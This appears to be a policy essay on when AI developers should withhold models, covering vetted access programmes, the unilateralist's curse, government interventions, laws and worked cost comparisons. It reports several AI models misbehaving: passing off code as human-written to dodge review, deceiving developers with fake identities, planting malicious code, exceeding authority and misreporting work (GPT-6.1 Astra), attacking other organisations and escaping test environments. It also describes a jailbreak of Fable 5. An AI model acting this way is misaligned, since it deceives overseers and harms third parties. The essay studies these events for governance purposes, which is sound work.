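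OpenAI has a similar programme, Trusted Access for Cyber. According to the security newsletter AppSec Santa (2026), OpenAI restricted GPT-5.4-Cyber to verified defenders on 30 April. In September it limited some of a single model's abilities to selected users, as Anthropic had done in June. Fried (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber capabilities*, reported that GPT-6 Astra would soon be released broadly but that only a limited group of testers could use its full power. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model's advanced cyber features*, reported that OpenAI considered the model much more capable at cyber tasks than GPT-5.6 Sol and was being especially careful after the Hugging Face break-in. The public version was out within days, according to a 4 September report by Fadilpašić (2026), *OpenAI warns about how good Astra model is at cracking cybersecurity*.

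On 5 November OpenAI launched GPT-6 Cyber, a restricted model. Riley (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*, describes it as a version of Astra. Anthropic creates Mythos by removing safeguards from its public model, whereas OpenAI gave GPT-6 Cyber extra training. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*, this training taught the model to find exploitable flaws while staying within the limits a researcher sets.

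Both companies also vet biologists. OpenAI does so through its review for GPT-Rosalind. Anthropic planned to give a small number of researchers a version of Fable 5 that kept the cyber safeguards but not the biology and chemistry ones, and it now takes applications through a Life Sciences Verification Program. It makes sense to lift only the safeguards that interfere with a person's work, because a biologist rarely needs to write exploits, and a stolen account exposes fewer hazardous capabilities if the other safeguards stay on.

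### Whom the vetting leaves out

Large institutions can qualify more easily because they already have security certificates, registered businesses and staff who can fill in the forms. Independent researchers cannot apply for the two higher tiers, however skilled they are. Anthropic offers a route for small testing firms, which need at least a year of business registration, two qualified testers, public information about their services and a recent example or reference.

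Location and customers can also count against an applicant. According to an earlier version of the rules, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* from the start of October, the company considers whether somebody could force an organisation to hand over its access. It is also more cautious about organisations that mainly serve the military, intelligence agencies or the police. These precautions are understandable, but an honest defender in a country with an authoritarian government may be unable to satisfy them.

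Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) argues that access to models has become a competitive advantage in the security industry, alongside talent, data and infrastructure. Consistent with this, Reclaim Security and Tamnoon advertised to potential customers that they had been accepted into the programme. The programme started slowly, and in late May AppSec Santa called its first group of members tiny and named only three companies.

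Defenders can get some of the benefit without passing the checks themselves. In August, Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* announced that business customers could use Mythos 5 in Claude Security, the company's code-scanning tool, and that security companies could build the model into their own products. Under the October rules, a vetted company can apply to offer a defensive product whose customers can neither give Claude instructions nor see its raw output. This should help a hospital that needs its software checked more than it helps a researcher with an unusual idea to test.

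### What the safeguards cannot cover

Safeguards and vetted access do not work for open-weight models. Once Kimi K3.1 Pro had matched Mythos 5 in AISI's simulated attacks, blocking the same skills in Fable 5 mainly stopped attackers who could not or would not run Kimi themselves. Safeguards on a hosted model, like withholding, are most valuable while that model is ahead of every open-weight one.

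Safeguards also don't protect a model whose weights are stolen. Anthropic thought a determined, well-resourced state would have a significant chance of getting at Mythos 5's biological abilities without the safeguards, for instance through such a theft. As with Mythos Preview, withholding the model from the public would not have removed this risk.

Screening requests also does little about a model that misbehaves on its own. For example, the system card reports that Mythos 5, when used within Anthropic, tried to pass off its code as a human's to avoid a second review. A request to finish some code is innocent, so a classifier designed to detect hacking or biology requests shouldn't block it. Fable 5 has the same weights, and Anthropic expected it to behave about as well as Mythos 5.

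Releasing Fable 5 also created new opportunities for harm, and Anthropic considered whether the model might sabotage research at another AI company or distort decisions inside a government. It rated its ability to monitor for this as weak, because it sees much less of what happens inside a customer's organisation than inside its own. It still judged the overall risk from misaligned behaviour to be very low, partly because its tests had found no sign that the model consistently pursued harmful goals of its own. Safety from this hazard therefore depended mostly on those tests being right, and the classifiers added little.

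OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber to stay within set limits. This addresses misbehaviour more directly than controlling which requests reach the model, because it is meant to change what the model does. It is also harder to verify, because a model might stay within its limits in tests but not elsewhere. OpenAI could release GPT-6 Astra by restricting its most dangerous hacking skills, but similar restrictions would not have fixed the deception reported in GPT-6.1 Astra, which the company shelved.

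## Who should decide what is withheld

In most cases so far, the developer has assessed its own model and decided for itself whether to withhold it. Self-interest may distort these decisions. But even if every developer cared only about the public good, letting each one decide separately would still lead to the release of too many dangerous models.

### Why separate decisions go wrong

Suppose five developers each have a model with the same hazardous capability, and that releasing it would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question carefully, but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release is fine. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that at least one of them releases the model is:

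1 − 0.9⁵ ≈ 41%

When each developer decides for itself whether to release a hazardous model, the most optimistic developer determines what happens, even if the developers' average judgement is excellent. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) named this problem the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. It resembles the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has probably overestimated what the item is worth.

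In one mathematical model, each agent estimates the value of an action with some random error. If the action's true value is negative by one standard deviation of that error, a single agent wrongly goes ahead about 16% of the time, and with four agents, the chance that at least one does is about half. A sensible agent would therefore require a larger apparent benefit when more agents could act. In one version of the model, an agent should act only if the apparent benefit exceeds 0.54 standard deviations when there are two agents, and one standard deviation when there are four.

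If five AI developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly releasing a hazardous model, and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one releases it is 41%. That figure is probably too high, because developers use similar tests and read each other's results, so they will often be right or wrong together. If all five always made the same mistake, the chance would be only 10%. But developers also earn money from releasing models, which makes each of them more likely to err towards release. The first release also reduces the risk added by the second, so one optimistic developer can change whether the others should withhold their models. The problem is worst for open weights, since nobody can undo their release.

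The opposite problem arises when anyone can block an action. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any of five countries can veto a resolution. A single regulator avoids both problems, but if it is overcautious, one mistake keeps a useful model from everyone. The table compares four arrangements, assuming each decider has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about any model.

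| Who decides | Chance that a harmful model gets out | Chance that nobody may release a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| Five developers, separately | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five bodies that must all agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| One body | 10% | 10% |
| A majority of five | 0.9% | 0.9% |

Majority voting works very well here, and Bostrom and colleagues suggest it, along with sharing information before deciding and deferring to existing laws or customs. Their best precedent is from 1974, when American microbiologists agreed to suspend research on recombinant DNA until they had discussed its safety. The suspension held until a conference the following February produced guidelines.

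A vote among AI companies would be less reassuring, because the companies all have an interest in selling their models and so might make the same mistake, and because the people who bear the risk would have no vote. Bostrom and colleagues consider giving a vote to everyone an action affects, but do not settle the question.

An online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, disputes the whole approach and observes that people tend to cite the curse when they want to stop somebody else from acting. Bostrom and colleagues themselves raise the case of Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most of his colleagues with access would presumably have objected. In a smaller example from AI, the students who published a replication of GPT-2 in 2019 ignored OpenAI's caution and, as far as anyone can tell, did no harm. But people may be more likely to remember the dissenters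 who turned out to be right. A dissenter's mistake also does more harm as models become more dangerous, so ignoring a developer's caution might be more harmful now than it was with GPT-2.

### What the companies' rules require

A company can bind itself in advance by publishing rules for release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), now in its third major version, is a voluntary framework under which the company publishes risk reports. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers both released and unreleased models, and describes a review that takes place before a model is deployed internally. It bases its overall judgement of the risk on a series of claims, such as that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely. In one section, Claude reviews the assessment, though it is not an independent reviewer.

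Anthropic also publishes safety goals for itself. According to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it met one of them in October 2026. The goal was to build an automated system that finds jailbreaks in its chemical and biological weapons safeguards at least as well as all its bug-bounty participants combined. Goals like this make a safe release more likely, but they don't determine which models Anthropic may release.

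The policy sets capability thresholds but does not appear to forbid releasing a model that crosses one. METR thought that Anthropic's models had plausibly crossed its early-warning threshold for automated AI research by July, and Anthropic kept selling Fable 5. The company also withheld Mythos Preview when the policy did not require it to. Anthropic can also move the thresholds. It put three new versions of the policy into force between 29 April and 8 July 2026, and the August report lists updated thresholds for both automated research and novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision is understandable when the science is changing so quickly, but it makes the policy a weak constraint on a company that badly wants to release a model.

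OpenAI comes closer to a prohibition. Its *Preparedness Framework* bars the release of a model that reaches the "High" capability threshold until the company has "sufficiently minimized" the associated risks. A model that reaches the "Critical" threshold also requires safeguards during development, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. But the framework doesn't ban the release of a Critical model. *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cybersecurity, meaning it could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI still released a public version, with stronger safeguards.

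The outcome therefore depends on who judges whether OpenAI has reduced the risk enough. A group of OpenAI leaders, the Safety Advisory Group, makes a recommendation, the company's leadership accepts or rejects it, and a board committee provides oversight. OpenAI revised the framework in 2025, and Digital Watch's *OpenAI updates safety rules amid AI race* reports that OpenAI may now adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without similar protections, though it promised to be cautious and open about any change. The unilateralist's curse could spread this way, with the least careful developer lowering the standard for a more careful one.

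OpenAI tightened its procedures after the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides work on a model into three stages: research, use by employees, and release to outsiders. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) explains that a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage. Before employees can use a model outside the research environment, OpenAI tests whether it behaves as intended and whether monitors would notice if it didn't. Before public release, OpenAI runs more tests, reviews any alerts from internal use, and has outsiders test its most capable models.

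The first of these reviews matters most for the dangers of internal use, because a model gains access to the internet and OpenAI's own systems at that point. The reviews can also lead OpenAI to hold back a model, as its decision on GPT-6.1 Astra suggests.

OpenAI wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Regulators of aviation and nuclear power already use them. But in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September, OpenAI called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that it would be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as they are in those industries. A safety case that the company both writes and approves is still useful, but only if critics can read it and challenge its specific claims.

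### The June 2026 interventions

The US government first overrode a developer's decision to release a model in June 2026, three days after the launch of Fable 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the government sent a letter on 12 June ordering the company to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company could not separate them from its other users, so it shut both models down for everyone in under five hours.

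Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, a law firm's guide for businesses, calls this the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model. Under export law, showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country can count as an export, so a company that had built Fable 5 into its internal software might have had to check the nationality of every employee who used it.

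#### The government's reason

The letter cited national security but gave no details. Anthropic understood that the government had learned of a jailbreak. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* reported that officials were worried about Chinese access to Mythos, and that a call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had added to the alarm. Amazon's researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 write proofs of concept, short programs that demonstrate a flaw is real. Security teams use them to understand and fix flaws, but attackers can develop them into exploits.

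Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow and essentially amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. The demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, already known flaws, and it said that other public models, including GPT-5.5, could do the same. It argued that no developer could make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks, so applying this standard to everyone would halt all new releases. It wanted the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law that was "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

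Many security researchers agreed with Anthropic about the order. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, organised an open letter opposing the order that nearly 150 security leaders signed. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, had seen Amazon's findings and wrote that the prompts were designed for defensive work. She thought any fix would make the model less useful to defenders. The critics also feared that American developers would remove skills that defenders relied on, while Chinese developers and hackers would keep using theirs.

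The critics' case is fairly strong. If weaker public models could do what Amazon had demonstrated, the added risk was small. Nationality is also a poor guide to who will misuse a model. But the evidence is somewhat one-sided, because the government never published its own, and it may have known something about Chinese access that it could not disclose. AISI had found some narrow jailbreaks before the launch, so officials had a reason to take a new one seriously. Even so, the government could have first asked Anthropic to block the specific technique, which is roughly how the dispute ended.

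#### The return of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of approved organisations. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Fable's Return and Fallout*, Anthropic had added safeguards against the technique that Amazon found. Some users then complained that Fable 5 had become worse at ordinary coding and refused basic questions about biology. Anthropic acknowledged that some routine coding requests would go to the weaker Opus 4.8, and promised to make the blocks more precise. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* quotes Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick as saying that his office had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" the model, although no law required this.

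By then the government had also intervened over OpenAI's next model, this time before its release. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's ChatGPT-5.6 gets the same banhammer treatment as Anthropic’s Mythos* reports that two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6. OpenAI agreed to start with a small group of customers, whom the government approved case by case. Even so, Lutnick reportedly phoned Sam Altman to warn him not to release the model publicly without approval. Altman told his staff that he hoped the delay would last a couple of weeks and that this was "not our preferred long-term model". OpenAI released the model more widely in July.

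Reviewing a model before its release is much less disruptive than recalling it afterwards, because no customers depend on it yet. But a request that comes with a warning from the Commerce Secretary isn't really voluntary, and OpenAI had no published standard to meet. An executive order signed earlier in June had asked developers to give the government access to new models 30 days before general release, and had set an August deadline for standard tests of their security risks. So the government was making decisions about particular models before it had settled how to judge them. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, warned that unexplained orders would make companies slow to release new models. If he is right, such orders would widen the gap between the models companies use internally and those they release.

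### What the law covers

The main laws on frontier models mostly require developers to assess and disclose risks. They differ in how far they cover models that developers never release.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. OpenAI's framework under this law, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, applies to severe harms such as a single incident that kills more than 50 people or causes $1 billion in damage. Some of the law's duties, including a public report on each new model, begin when the developer makes the model available to outsiders. Others cover the developer's own use of its models. Its framework must address catastrophic risks from that use, including the risk that a model evades human oversight, and the developer must send the state regular summaries of its assessments.

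OpenAI interprets the statute's provision on internal risk fairly narrowly. Its framework covers released models, but it covers internal ones only "in some cases", for risks that involve a model getting around oversight. That does not clearly cover an employee using a withheld model to attack a rival, although the statute mentions evading oversight as only one example of internal risk.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The ban covered a developer's own use of the model, except for development and testing. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December, she secured amendments that dropped the ban and brought the law close to California's. The law takes effect in January 2027.

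The European Union's AI Act places duties on companies that put general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties for models that pose systemic risks. A model that a company uses only for internal processes can fall outside the Act. If the company intends to sell the model, the accompanying code of practice also covers risks during development. Companies that sign the code agree to proceed with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI repeats this promise in its framework, but each company largely sets its own definition of acceptable risk.

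| | Duties triggered by release | Internal use | Power to stop a release |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Public report on each new model | Framework and regular summaries to the state | None |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | None |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Risk assessment, testing and incident reports | Covered during development of a model meant for sale; purely internal models can fall outside | The European Commission can restrict or recall a model |

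Only the EU has a legal process designed for ordering a company to withhold a model. The American states rely on making developers keep their own promises, which can be hard to enforce. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without a safeguard that its own framework required (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI considered the framework's wording ambiguous, though Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, thought it was perfectly clear. OpenAI also said the model lacked the long-range autonomy that would have triggered the safeguard, but admitted that it had no definitive test for such autonomy. If a company writes both the rule and the test for whether it applies, a regulator will struggle to prove a violation.

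Courts can also consider what happens inside a company. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that AI agents had escaped their testing environments at least 80 times, and asked the court to order safeguards. A lawsuit can address conduct that no AI statute covers, but usually only after something has gone wrong.

### Companies, governments and independent bodies

Developers have the most expertise, because they trained the model, can run any test on it, and see how people use it. They also have the worst conflict of interest, since they gain from a profitable release and sometimes from a well-publicised refusal to release. They answer mainly to investors and customers, who would not bear most of the harm from a cyberattack or an epidemic.

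Governments can consider harm to everybody, and they have secret intelligence about attackers that no company can match. Their technical ability varies: the UK's AISI found jailbreaks in Fable 5 within hours, whereas security experts doubted how much cybersecurity talent the Trump administration had kept after a series of departures. Governments have conflicts of interest too. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to provide a model without limits on mass surveillance and autonomous weapons. A government that wants fewer restrictions for itself and is already in a dispute with a developer is not a neutral judge of that developer's safeguards, though the dispute doesn't prove that the June order was retaliation.

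In principle, a government is more accountable than a company, because voters can replace it and courts can overturn its decisions. But this accountability requires the government to give reasons for what it decides. Anthropic, for example, could hardly contest a government letter that did not describe the danger.

Independent evaluators have fewer conflicts of interest, and some have a lot of expertise. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce would examine its models and safeguards from inside the company. The arrangement includes disclosure of conflicts, cooling-off periods and a way to resolve disputes. Anthropic has embedded evaluators too, and Amodei notes that a White House accord encourages other companies to do the same. But evaluators depend on the companies for access, which might make them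 reluctant to be harsh. They also have no democratic mandate, so it would be odd to give a small nonprofit the final say over a product that hundreds of millions of people use.

A reasonable solution is to divide the decision. Developers could remain free to withhold a model on their own, because if one is too cautious, another can still offer something similar. Release needs more outside control, since one mistake can spread a dangerous capability. Independent evaluators could check the developer's evidence, and a public agency could block a release under criteria that it published beforehand. The agency would need to give reasons, meet a deadline and allow appeals. The deadline is important because officials will be blamed for a disaster but not for a useful model that never appeared, so they have an incentive to keep asking for more tests. The agency would also need some authority over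 internal use, or a developer could avoid scrutiny by never releasing its most dangerous model.

Both leading American developers now support parts of this. Anthropic has called for a legal process to block unsafe releases. OpenAI wants national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities, and has endorsed California bills on independent safety assessment and standards for AI auditors. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* also calls for stronger public institutions to test models before release. Their support is welcome, but it invites the charge of regulatory capture. *Fable's Return and Fallout* raises this concern and questions whether governments should intervene at all, but holds that any intervention should at least be predictable. The article discloses that Andrew Ng, the founder of DeepLearning.AI, sits on Amazon's board.

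A national agency would not remove the unilateralist's curse between countries. Bostrom and colleagues point out that if everyone defers to their own country's laws, the country that views an action most favourably is most likely to allow it. An American agency could have blocked Fable 5 indefinitely, but it could not have stopped Moonshot AI from publishing the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro in November.

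## When withholding is warranted

An agency with the power to block releases would need published criteria, and a developer deciding for itself should have them too. Seven conditions follow from the arguments for and against withholding:

1. The model could cause severe harm.
2. Its release would add substantially to what people can already do.
3. No lesser measure, such as a guarded public version, would remove most of the danger.
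4. Somebody will use the delay to reduce the danger.
5. The developer restricts its own use of the model to match the hazard.
6. Outsiders can check the evidence.
7. The developer sets a date on which it will reconsider.

A developer that withholds a dangerous model should also restrict its own use of the model, bring in outsiders and set a review date. Failing to do so doesn't by itself justify releasing the model. A company that discovers a frightening ability can reasonably withhold the model first and bring in outsiders a few weeks later, because a release, unlike a delay, cannot always be reversed.

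### Why each condition matters

Almost any useful tool can hurt somebody, so if the bar for harm were low, a developer could justify withholding almost any model. Estimates of harm are also so rough that a small predicted harm might turn out to be zero. The bar in OpenAI's governance framework, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, makes sense for an epidemic or an attack on a power grid but less so for ordinary crime. If a model helped criminals steal $1,000 from each of a million people, the total would reach $1 billion without any single incident coming close. The bar should also count total harm.

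Marginal risk matters because withholding a model protects nobody if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. But a developer can abuse this condition by arguing that a rival will soon publish something similar anyway. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) says researchers should disregard this argument and ask what they would want the whole field to do. Otherwise each developer can use the others as a reason to publish, and everybody publishes. This seems right for future releases, but it can't apply to models that are already out, because withholding a new model doesn't make them unavailable.

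A developer should also look for a less restrictive measure, since withholding a whole model to block one skill deprives people of its other uses. Companies disagree about when safeguards are good enough. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was pausing some model work, days after Anthropic insisted its own safety measures were solid enough that it did not need to slow down. Each company was judging its own models, so both could have been right, but outsiders had no common standard for checking.

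The delay should also give somebody time to reduce the risk. In its proposals on democratic governance, OpenAI describes the present as a "defender's window", a brief period in which AI can give defenders an advantage that may not last. Defenders benefit only if they repair their systems in that time. When the hazard is the model's own misbehaviour, the developer's researchers are the ones who need the time. If the possible harm is grave enough, however, keeping a capability scarce may be worth the drawbacks even if nobody uses the delay to prepare. The developer should then explain what would end the delay.

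Restrictions on internal use should depend on what the developer fears. A developer worried about criminals should secure the weights and limit which employees can use the model. If the concern is the model's own behaviour, the developer should limit what the model can access and keep it from helping to train a successor.

Outside verification matters because the developer supplies most of the estimates and has money at stake in the result. A review date matters because a delay can stop being useful as soon as a rival releases a comparable model, while users' losses continue. Employees who are used to having the best model to themselves may be slow to point this out.

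### A worked comparison

This example uses invented figures to illustrate the formula for the net value of a delay, *M* + *D* − *B* − *G*.

Suppose that releasing a model, even with the best available safeguards, would cause $100 million a month in harm from extra misuse. A five-month delay would prevent $500 million of this harm, and fixes made during the delay would prevent another $200 million later. Users would lose $80 million a month, or $400 million in total, and we value the added internal risk at $100 million. The delay would therefore have a net benefit of $200 million.

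If a rival releases a comparable model after two months, withholding averts no further misuse. Defenders have had only two of the five months, so their fixes avert only $80 million. If the developer still waits the full five months, the delay loses $220 million. The last column of the table shows the result if the developer instead ends the delay when the rival's model appears, assuming that the internal risk builds up evenly.

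| Invented figures, in millions of dollars | Model stays scarce for five months | Rival arrives after two months, delay continues | Rival arrives after two months, delay ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse averted (*M*) | 500 | 200 | 200 |
| Later harm averted by fixes (*D*) | 200 | 80 | 80 |
| Benefits users lose (*B*) | −400 | −400 | −160 |
| Added internal risk (*G*) | −100 | −100 | −40 |
| Net value (*V*) | **+200** | **−220** | **+80** |

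In this example, reconsidering at two months is worth $300 million, which is more than the delay would have gained if everything had gone to plan. The delay's value also depends heavily on what defenders do. If they had fixed nothing during the original five months, the delay would have exactly broken even.

Better safeguards can reverse the result too. If a guarded release would stop 90% of the misuse, the five-month delay would prevent only $50 million in harm from misuse. The fixes would also prevent less harm, because safeguards would already give defenders time. If the fixes prevented $20 million in harm, the delay would result in a net loss of $430 million.

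The internal risk is the least reliable figure because nobody has a good way to put a price on it. Someone who agreed with every other figure but put this one at $400 million instead of $100 million would conclude that the original delay caused a net loss of $100 million. Two careful people could therefore agree about hackers, safeguards and users but still disagree about a delay.

### What each side accepts

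| Condition | Developers that withhold | Critics who doubt the danger or the motive | Critics who fear internal use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe harm | Accept | Accept, but often doubt that a given model qualifies | Accept |
| Marginal risk | Accept | Accept, and complain that developers rarely measure it | Accept, but also weigh longer-term risks |
| No lesser measure | Accept, and judge it themselves | Accept, and think lesser measures usually suffice | Accept, and want a guarded release soon |
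| A delay someone will use | Accept | Dispute that enough defenders get to use it | Dispute that it outweighs the public's lost experience |
| Restricted internal use | Accept in part | Accept where the developer gives safety as its reason | Accept, and consider it essential |
| Outside verification | Accept, with redactions | Accept, and consider it essential | Accept, but not as a substitute for release |
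| A review date | Have rarely set one | Accept | Accept, and want it early |

Nobody seriously defends withholding a model that is harmless or adds nothing to what attackers already have. Disputes about severe harm and marginal risk are mostly factual, and more tests like ExploitBench could settle many of them. The dispute over internal use will be harder to settle because it is partly about money and power. A developer that kept its best model out of its own research would risk losing its lead, so developers will probably resist limits on internal use most.

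### When knowledge favours attackers

Shevlane and Dafoe's questions about attackers and defenders help developers judge whether a delay will be useful. For software flaws, the answers usually favour publication once a patch is ready.

The case for withholding is stronger when publication helps attackers and defenders cannot easily respond. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from one ordinary key. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, which every affected building would have had to do separately. Nuclear weapons are an extreme case, because a centrifuge design helps a country enrich uranium but does not help anyone build better shelters against an attack.

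Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research would favour attackers more often than publishing software flaws does. They expected attackers to use AI to exploit social habits, which a software update cannot fix. In one of their examples, criminals used synthetic speech to impersonate a chief executive on the phone. People could protect themselves by no longer trusting familiar voices, but that would be a serious loss.

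Their conclusion suits GPT-2, the model that had prompted the debate, better than it suits Mythos Preview, whose main use was finding and exploiting software flaws. But releasing such a model is still riskier than publishing a flaw, because defenders can learn from a flaw report what to repair, whereas attackers can use a model to find other flaws that nobody has reported.

They also observe that publishing knowledge makes the most difference to people who are skilled enough to apply it but not to discover it. A capable AI model supplies some of the skill needed to apply it, so more people can use what is published. A model can therefore raise the risk from knowledge that has been public for years.

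### A model that can hack

Claude Mythos Preview met most of the conditions for withholding in April 2026. It could write exploits that public models could not, Anthropic had no adequate safeguards ready, and its partners had thousands of unpatched flaws to fix. But Anthropic set no date for reviewing the decision, and much of the marginal risk of releasing it had gone by the time OpenAI made GPT-5.6 Sol broadly available in July.

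OpenAI's handling of GPT-6 Astra suggests that a developer can now withhold much less. On 7 August, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities and was expanding its safety tests. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that the company released the model less than four weeks later and restricted only the model's strongest hacking abilities to trusted testers.

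OpenAI also restricted its internal work. Its safety overview for the model lists stricter isolation, encryption of saved versions, monitoring of everything the model did, including its written reasoning, and an alignment test that the model had to pass before internal use. *Path to Astra* adds that OpenAI held back some larger training runs for future versions while it set stricter requirements, and restarted a large one on 28 August. These measures came only after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, but they match the hazards because they make it harder for thieves to steal the model and for the model to escape.

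When a model can write exploits, withholding that capability for a few months seems warranted, but withholding its other capabilities usually doesn't. Open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones on hacking by roughly four to seven months, so developers could reasonably review the decision after three months, or sooner if a rival catches up.

### A model that can help make a pathogen

The best trial so far found that mid-2025 models gave novices no significant help with laboratory biology, so those models probably did not add enough risk to justify withholding them. A later model might add enough risk, for instance by guiding a competent biologist through making a virus more contagious.

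Such a model could do enormous harm that is hard to include in the comparison. A 1% chance of an outbreak that did $50 billion of damage has an expected cost of $500 million, the same as the five months of misuse in the invented example. People can estimate losses from hacking partly from experience, but they have almost no experience of deliberate epidemics, so the 1% could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction.

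Delaying a model's release by a few months would do little to prepare defenders, since vaccines and better detection usually take years to develop. Withholding only the weights looks more promising. Few people have a legitimate need for help in making viruses more contagious, so the public would lose little if a hosted model reliably refused to provide it. Users could remove those refusals if the weights were open, so a developer should probably withhold them indefinitely while offering a guarded version of the model.

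#### The H5N1 papers

Biologists had a similar dispute in 2011 and 2012 over research papers on H5N1 bird flu. The virus had killed more than half of the roughly 600 people known to have caught it, but it rarely passed from person to person. Two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in the United States, separately produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. In December 2011 a US government advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* publish the general conclusions but leave out the details that would let others repeat the work.

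Supporters of full publication argued that laboratories tracking bird flu needed to know the mutations to recognise a dangerous strain in the wild. Opponents replied that few laboratories could act on the information, while a single malicious group might be enough to start a pandemic. The board's compromise depended on getting the missing details to scientists who needed them, but nobody had a workable system for this. In March 2012 the board reviewed revised papers and reversed its position, voting unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's and 12 to 6 for Fouchier's. Both had appeared in full by the end of June.

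A plan to withhold something from the public but share it with defenders therefore needs a working system of vetted access from the start. AI developers now have such systems, so partial withholding is more practical for them than it was for the journals.

In January 2012, leading flu researchers also agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days, and the pause lasted about a year. A virus could have escaped from a laboratory whether or not the papers were published, so the pause reduced a risk that censoring them would not have. Likewise, a developer makes a mistake if it keeps a dangerous model from the public but runs it freely inside the company, because withholding the model does not reduce the risks of internal use.

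Nobody is publicly known to have misused the H5N1 papers. Repeating the experiments took a well-equipped laboratory and years of training, so most people who might have wanted to misuse the papers lacked the ability. A model that could coach them through the work would give some of them that ability, and would do the same for every other published method. The absence of known misuse is therefore only weak evidence that releasing such a model would be safe.

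### GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 as the model behind ChatGPT and its coding tool, Codex, but cancelled the launch after the model failed safety tests. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, explained that the model was less lazy than its predecessor but fell short on staying within its authority and on how it reported its work to users (Stanciuc, 2026, *OpenAI cancels October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*).

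These faults may be connected to the improvement. *OpenAI won't release next Astra model over safety worries* (Kobie, 2026) reports Jain's view that developers have to balance keeping a model within its task against getting it to persist when it meets difficulty. A model that treats a missing permission as one more obstacle will finish more jobs, including some it should have abandoned. If it then describes its work inaccurately, the user may not find out.

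Releasing GPT-6.1 Astra would probably have added risk, even though GPT-6 Astra, which was already on sale, was not especially safe. *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026) describes tests by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6 Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and inserted malicious code into open-source projects. These were simulations, and the model often seemed to know it, but it carried out unsanctioned attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. GPT-6.1 Astra was even more deceptive. Jain's quoted remarks do not quantify the added risk.

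On the public evidence, OpenAI was right to withhold the model. Lesser measures would have helped little, since neither vetting customers nor blocking requests stops a model from misbehaving on its own. OpenAI could perhaps have released the model without letting it use tools or other software, but that would have undercut what was supposed to be its main advantage, doing demanding work with less human help. Users lost fairly little because they still had GPT-6 Astra and its competitors.

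OpenAI did less well on the conditions that concern its own conduct. According to Ray, Jain said that OpenAI wanted to be safe when developing models internally as well as when releasing them. OpenAI also planned to build future versions of GPT-6 on the same base model while it worked on the faults. This gives the delay a purpose but keeps a closely related system in use. Jackson points out that outsiders have to take the company's word that it will do this safely, after its agents had repeatedly attacked other organisations.

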